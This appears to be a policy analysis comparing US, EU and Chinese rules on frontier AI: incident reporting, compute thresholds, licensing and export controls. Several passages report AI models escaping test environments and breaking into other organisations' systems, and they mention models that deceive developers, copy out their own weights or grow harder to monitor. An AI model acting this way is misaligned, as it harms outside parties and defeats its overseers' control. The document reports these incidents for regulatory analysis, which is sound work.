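OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, made at the government's request, is the best example of how voluntary review works in practice, although it predates the framework. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand and had told it which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this announcement and an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI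 the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

Critics on the left and right call this de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own. On the right, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

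They are right about the pressure on OpenAI, but the public evidence is one order and one short delay, both from June. That does not show whether the government holds up ordinary releases. This arrangement also lacks things a real licensing law would offer, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. BGR takes a milder view and calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

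Several proposals would keep the system but open part of it to outsiders. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Commerce publish criteria for restricting a model, because companies need predictability when deciding whether to join. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends public criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would require the government to reveal its cyber tests.

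### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page agreement with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and stop it from hacking into systems;
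- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord goes beyond the June order by covering biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, and by applying during training and after release. But the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers provides for sending them to the government, so an auditor could find a serious problem in a model without any official hearing of it.

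The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it.

It also had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced its timeline, but they will find it harder to judge the audits, which have no completion date.

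### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws are mandatory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version is much closer to SB 53. The table gives the main terms of SB 53 as signed and of the RAISE Act as amended.

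| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year |
| Main document to publish | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
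| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Each state's attorney general enforces its law. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, and a test based on training costs instead of revenue.

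California's compute threshold counts the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Only those above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, and only they face civil penalties. A startup with revenue of $50 million that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report a critical safety incident but would not face the $1 million penalty if it failed to.

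SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can penalize them if they don't. The law sets no safety standard of its own, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework.

Most of what SB 53 requires reaches the public only when a developer releases a model. The main exception is a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, which a large developer must send to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release, so this summary may be the most useful early information that any US authority is legally entitled to receive. It is also the closest requirement in force to the quarterly federal reports that BIS proposed in 2024. The office may share incident reports with the federal government.

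### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, such as an attack with a biological weapon;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

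If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first of these. That is a large gap for export control, since weight theft was the main worry behind the 2025 license requirement.

The hacking incidents of 2026 fall into a similar gap. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. As worded, SB 53 requires companies to report a break-in that injures nobody only if it causes catastrophic harm or involves the kind of deception described above. SB 53 therefore probably did not require the companies to disclose these incidents, though they may have had other reasons to do so.

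It is hard to tell how well SB 53 is working because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymized annual summary is not due until 2027. The attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under the law. It has come up in a private class action against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball writes that the plaintiffs rely on California's computer-crime law and reject the defense that the AI acted autonomously, apparently citing SB 53 on that point. The plaintiffs could not seek SB 53's civil penalties themselves because only the attorney general can.

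SB 53 lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of California's incident-reporting rules if the Office of Emergency Services designates it and its reporting standards are at least as strict. The June framework would be a poor candidate while it remains secret, since nobody could compare its standards with California's.

### The federal bills

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). The bill uses California's compute threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those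 used in any later substantial modification. It also covers developers that have only started training such a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The two drafts differ most on who checks the models and who can stop them.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
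| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | Public disclosures, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Outside evaluators must report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours |
| Licensing of evaluators | Required | None; evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or limit it in an emergency | Commerce has to persuade a federal court |
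| State frontier-AI laws | Overridden | Overridden, with a further bar on states suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies to models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic's draft uses similar figures but counts only harm from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model.

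The court procedure favors the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

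The draft goes far in the opposite direction from Commerce's letter to Anthropic, because officials would have to prove an imminent danger to a judge. That would be slow if a model was already helping people attack hospitals. Officials could act quickly and still face court review if they could issue an emergency order that lapsed within days unless a court confirmed it, but neither bill is known to allow this.

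Hashim's other main objection is to the rules for evaluators, whom labs could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who had defended the 2024 BIS proposal, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Commerce could not respond by raising standards, because the draft does not let it set any. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

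Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but not state child-safety laws. Any weakness in a federal law would then matter more, because states could no longer fill the gaps. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Neither proposal is close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the science committee is also due to consider it. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that consensus was "elusive" and that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Duball adds that Trump still opposes federal legislation. The state laws will therefore probably remain the only compulsory reporting rules for some time.

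### Who can predict coverage, and when

The June order uses a capability trigger, while SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference for those who administer or must comply with these rules is when anyone can know that a model is covered.

| Point in time | Compute trigger (SB 53) | Capability trigger (June order) |
| --- | --- | --- |
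| Before training | The developer can calculate whether it will cross the threshold | The developer can only guess from earlier models |
| During training | The total rises at a known rate | The developer can ask the government for a determination |
| After training | The developer knows its total; outsiders can estimate it | The NSA decides after classified tests |
| After a later upgrade | The developer adds the new operations | The model may need another test |
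| If the threshold changes | Lawmakers amend a public statute | Officials can change the level without telling the public |

A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations can know months in advance that SB 53 will apply, and have its documents ready on time. The revenue test is just as predictable because it uses the previous year's accounts. Under the June order, the same developer might not learn that its model is covered until a few weeks before a planned launch, and would then have to decide whether to delay while the government examined the model.

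Experience reduces this uncertainty for the largest companies. Once the NSA has told a developer that one model is covered, the developer can reasonably expect that a successor that is better at hacking will be covered too. The order also allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which should help. A newcomer has no earlier result to go by, and its investors and customers have even less information.

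The capability trigger also takes the government more work to apply. California can check a compute total against training logs and chip records, while federal agencies have to keep replacing their cyber tests as models improve. One advantage of keeping the tests secret is that developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on them.

An unpredictable trigger is tolerable in a voluntary system, where a company that guesses wrong breaks no law. If Congress attached fines to such a trigger, companies would have a strong argument that they lacked fair notice of what the law required. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by using compute to decide who must report and imminent catastrophic risk to decide when the Commerce Secretary may intervene.

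## The European Union's notification duty and dual-use list

The European Union uses a compute trigger, as California does, but its central authority can also order a model off the market. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers general-purpose models that companies supply in the EU, wherever the training took place, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces its rules for these models. A separate law, the Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), covers exports from the EU, and national authorities issue the licenses.

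### Supplying a model in the EU

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available there commercially, even free of charge. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this includes offering the model through downloads, chatbots, phone apps or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model.

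A company in California or Hangzhou can become a provider under EU law without sending its weights to Europe, so the EU does not have to decide whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. That question made the June 2026 order to Anthropic doubtful.

A developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the EU market. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe despite the exclusion, the customer becomes the provider. The rules can also cover a model kept in-house, because the Commission counts internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

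The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must do:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Whether these duties cover a model usually depends on the Commission's indicator of 10^23 operations. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

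### Notice within two weeks

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider has heavier duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first.

The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before the main training run. A company that decides on March 1 to do a run of 3 × 10^25 operations should notify the Commission by March 15, even if training starts in May. A company that plans 8 × 10^24 operations does not have to notify, but it must keep counting. If it later decides to add 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25 and the two-week notification period begins.

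The Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model, a point the 2024 BIS draft left unclear.

The notice can be short, giving the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explaining how the provider estimated it. The provider does not need permission or a reply before training.

Article 52 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one, so outsiders do not know which models companies have reported to it. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. This later deadline probably applies to most of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above the threshold by mid-2025.

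### Contesting or extending the classification

A provider that contests the classification in its notice must meet the systemic-risk duties while the Commission considers the argument. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its views. If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

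The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, test results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

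The Commission could use this power to designate a distilled model that ranks near the top on benchmarks but stays below the compute threshold, if an official notices the model and argues for designating it. It does not appear to have announced any designations so far.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

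### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that meets the one-third test for modifying someone else's model has to document only its own changes and training data if the original model had no systemic risk. If the original model had systemic risk, the company takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company that modified it would become the provider of the modified version if it used roughly a third of that, or 1.3 × 10^25. A company that spent 10^24 operations on adapting the model to legal work would stay far below this threshold. The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model.

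The test assumes that the modifier is acting for itself. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the weights may stay on the developer's servers. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

### What systemic-risk providers must do

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

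The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The June 2026 US order covers only cyber abilities.

The act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signatories write a safety and security framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before placing the model on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before launch.

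Two parts of the code's safety and security chapter bear directly on the worries behind US export controls.

Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. At a minimum, they must plan for insiders and for outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The similar BIS exemption of 2025 compared models by training compute instead of capability.

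A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it, including when someone steals the model's weights or the model copies them out itself. California's SB 53 requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The EU is therefore more likely than any US authority to be officially told of a theft from an American laboratory that causes neither.

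The code also requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

The first signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list. Refusing to sign does not release a company from Article 55.

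### The limits of the open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duty to notify as one that keeps its weights private.

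The guidelines also define "open-source" more strictly than everyday usage does. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A license fails this test if it allows only research use, or if it requires large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licenses have. A model also fails if it is available only on a website that shows users paid advertisements.

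A developer may verify users' identities and ban especially dangerous uses. But the Commission does not accept checks that unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer that excluded Chinese users to satisfy the US government could therefore lose the EU exemption.

The act does not ban publishing dangerous weights outright, but the provider has to assess and reduce the risks beforehand. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a model off the market. An order issued after publication could remove the official download page in Europe but not the copies people had already made.

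### Powers without a fine so far

Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and fine providers.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

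The Commission's strongest power is control over the product itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said at a press briefing on September 11 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This power is close to what Commerce used against Anthropic in June, but it comes from a published law that covers every provider, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

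The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office relies partly on outsiders for information and has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to September 1. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in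 August, supports the earlier date.

### The agent incidents

The first hard cases were the hacking incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, and argues that the act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

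In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

In October the AI Office was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Commission later sent more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are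 getting harder to monitor.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. An unreleased model that escapes during a test seems to fit that exception.

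The Commission's best answer is that, under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and the provider must assess and reduce risks throughout. This argument is persuasive for a model that the company later releases in Europe, or for a new version of one already on sale there. It is much weaker for a model that the company never releases, unless internal use counts as placing it on the market. The wording favors the companies on purely experimental models, which is a serious gap because these may be their most capable ones.

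The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or removed a model from the market so far. Uuk summarizes an open letter that urges the Commission to move from asking questions to running evaluations and, if necessary, to imposing fines and removing models. The letter also points out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their compute figures and test results.

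### The threshold and the Digital Omnibus

Recital 111 calls for officials to adjust the threshold over time and to add tests of model capability. The European Commission has done neither. Raising the threshold would leave the AI Office's small staff with fewer models to supervise.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, seems to have left the notification duty unchanged, since the Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The package mainly delayed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

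### How the Dual-Use Regulation works

The Dual-Use Regulation is the EU's counterpart to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It applies directly in all 27 member states, but national authorities, such as BAFA in Germany, handle license applications, and national law sets the penalties. The main control list, Annex I, largely combines lists that international groups of governments have agreed on. Its codes follow the same pattern as the US codes.

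An exporter needs authorization to send a listed item to any destination outside the EU. General authorizations cover many exports to close partners such as the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Within the EU, companies can move all but the most sensitive listed items freely. A Berlin company could send controlled technology to a partner in Warsaw without a license in most cases, whereas the US weights rule of 2025 would have treated Germany and Poland differently.

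The regulation also treats intangible transfers as exports, such as emailing software or technology to someone outside the EU or making it available to them electronically. Reading a controlled document aloud over the telephone can count too. But the regulation has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule. A Chinese engineer who lives in Munich and works for a German company can usually see controlled technology there without an export license, though separate rules cover technical assistance to visitors from outside the EU.

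For items not on the list, the regulation has "catch-all" clauses based on end use. Under Article 4, a national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a license because the item is or may be intended for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military items that someone exported without permission.

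An exporter that already knows of such a use must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. Article 5 has a similar clause for cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. It covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it would normally exclude a general-purpose model.

An Article 4 notice resembles the is-informed letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic, but its grounds are narrower. "Military end use" mostly means building an item into weapons or using it to develop, produce or maintain them. Using a model to analyze intelligence would not obviously qualify.

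The military clause may not apply to exports to China. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the EU, the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989.

### No entry for model weights

Annex I has no entry comparable to the former US 4E091. The update that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and certain advanced computing chips, but not AI models or their weights. No later amendment appears to have added them. A French developer could therefore send its unpublished weights to a company in Brazil without a license, unless a catch-all clause, a national list or sanctions applied.

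If a model used a listed type of encryption software, that would be a reason to control the encryption, not the weights. Published weights would be even harder to control, because the list generally exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further distribution.

Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Spain, the Netherlands and France have used national measures since 2023, mainly for quantum technology, chips and chipmaking equipment. None of these measures appears to cover model weights.

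One member state's national list can affect exports from another. If France added certain model weights to its list, Germany could require a German company to get a license to export similar weights, but only after telling the company that the export raised security concerns. Without that notice, the German company could export them without a license, while a French competitor would need one. The Commission has urged governments to coordinate their lists, but it cannot add an item to a national list on its own.

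### Cloud access

The Dual-Use Regulation does not mention cloud computing specifically, so its effect depends on what crosses the border.

A company that puts controlled technology on a server outside the EU is exporting it. German authorities generally also treat storage on a server inside the EU as an export if people outside can open the files. Unlike the EAR, the regulation has no express exemption for encrypted storage, so companies depend more on guidance from their national authority.

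A customer in Brazil who sends questions to a model hosted in Paris receives answers but no weights. Under the EU wording, "making available in an electronic form", one could argue that the developer has made the model itself available. That argument is weaker under the US definition of a release. The EU wording could also mean that a customer must be able to obtain the software, not just use it. The Commission does not appear to have settled this, but it rarely matters while no models are on the dual-use list.

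The effective limit on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in Europe comes from US rules. If a Chinese company rents chips in Finland, no chips leave the EU, and the EU regulation has no equivalent of the US rule of November 2026. That rule applies to US-controlled chips abroad, so the Finnish data center may still need a license from BIS.

### Entering the market and leaving the EU

The notification duty covers models entering the EU market, while the dual-use list covers exports leaving the EU. The table shows how both laws treat a closed model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, assuming that no catch-all clause, national list or sanction applies.

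| Event | AI Act | Dual-Use Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US developer sells access to customers in Spain | The developer must notify and meet the systemic-risk duties | Not relevant, because nothing leaves the EU |
| A French developer sells the model in France and sends a copy to Brazil | The same duties, because of the sales in France | An export of an unlisted item, so no license |
| A French developer supplies the model only to Brazil | Probably no provider duties, unless its internal use counts | The same |
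| A German company sends its unreleased model to a customer in Poland | Supplying the customer places the model on the EU market | A transfer within the EU, so no license |

The third row shows the weak point in the EU rules. A European developer that served only foreign customers could train a model well above the threshold without notifying the Commission, then send the weights abroad without a license. Few companies would give up the whole European market for that freedom, but a developer working for a single foreign government might have no European sales to lose.

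## China's technology export catalogue and model filing system

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls exports of AI technology, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, controls AI services offered to the Chinese public. In October 2026, MOFCOM proposed extending its export controls to large models.

### The Export Control Law and the 2024 regulations

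The Export Control Law took effect on December 1, 2020. It covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, along with other goods, technologies and services that bear on national security. Article 2 of China Daily's English text, *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), applies both to sending a controlled item out of China and to a Chinese citizen or company providing one to a foreign person or organization. Under the second part, which resembles the US deemed export rule, a Beijing laboratory would apparently need a license to show controlled technology to a French engineer on its staff.

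Article 12's catch-all requires a license for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the item may endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. MOFCOM can therefore impose a license requirement on a single company by notifying it, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does with an is-informed letter. "National security" is a broader ground than the military-intelligence rule behind the June order to Anthropic. Unlicensed exports worth at least 500,000 yuan carry a fine of five to ten times their value.

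Regulations on dual-use items took effect on December 1, 2024, replacing separate rules for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related exports. An exporter can apply for a license for one shipment to one user or, with a good compliance record, for a general license that lasts up to three years. For some exports, it only has to file information to receive a certificate. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, MOFCOM can also ban exports to particular countries or buyers, according to Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024).

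China's dual-use lists do not appear to have an entry for AI models or their weights. The AI entries are in a different document.

### The catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish the catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law, not the Export Control Law. It dates from 2001, and the ministries revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. Nobody may export prohibited technologies, and exporting restricted ones requires a license. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes in its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, that the catalogue doesn't explain how officials review applications.

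The procedure is in the regulations on technology imports and exports, and it starts unusually early:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, which review the proposal together with the science authorities and decide within 30 working days.
2. If they agree, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter hold substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer and sign a contract.
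3. The exporter submits the signed contract, and the authorities grant or refuse the license within 15 working days.

The Chinese rules allow officials to stop a deal before the two sides have seriously discussed a price, whereas a US exporter can negotiate a sale before applying to BIS.

### The algorithm behind TikTok

The ministries added two kinds of AI technology to the restricted list on August 28, 2020. One was interactive AI interfaces, such as speech and text recognition. The other was technology that analyzes data to recommend content to individual users, as TikTok does. At the time, President Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell the app's US business. Taipei Times (2020) reported that a trade expert quoted by the state news agency Xinhua thought the new entries could cover ByteDance's technology.

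Neither entry mentioned ByteDance, but because of their timing they gave Beijing a veto over the most valuable part of the sale, the recommendation algorithm, which ByteDance could not hand over without a license. The company could still sell offices, contracts and a brand without Chinese permission.

A 2024 US law revived the demand that ByteDance sell TikTok's US business, and in September 2025 the US and Chinese governments announced a framework for a deal. Chinese officials said the framework included a license to use the algorithm and that they would review the technology export according to law. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the US business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, and the venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

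Licensing a restricted technology abroad still counts as an export under Chinese rules, so the deal presumably needed MOFCOM's approval. The ministry does not appear to have published an export license or its conditions. China never publicly used the two general catalogue entries to block a specific transaction, but they helped turn a sale of the algorithm into a license.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

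Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. The company raised $75 million in a round led by the US investment firm Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), reincorporating in Singapore let it avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies.

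Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. MOFCOM said in January that it would check the deal against China's rules on export control, technology exports and foreign investment. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its acquisition of Manus. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On August 11, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data going back to December 29, the date of the acquisition. Beijing had made its decision more than three months earlier, citing national security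 (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Even the state newspaper China Daily called the reversal "rare" (*Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

The technology catalogue may have played no formal part in the planning commission's order. The commission reviews foreign investment for security risks, so the order probably rested on that power and not on a refused export license. For other founders, the legal basis may matter less than the fact that Manus was still within Beijing's reach after moving its headquarters and much of its work to Singapore. But Manus is only one case, and its product had been developed in China less than a year before the sale. A company that left earlier, or never had Chinese staff, would be harder for Beijing to control.

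### The October 2026 draft

Over the summer, China seemed to be heading toward much tighter rules. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign use of their best models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Anthropic's Mythos had added to officials' worries about keeping control of advanced models. The same day, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that the rules might be about to change.

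The proposal that followed on October 16 was milder. MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and 17 concern biomedicine and solar power. Exports of 14 of the 40 technologies would be prohibited, and exports of the other 26 would need a license.

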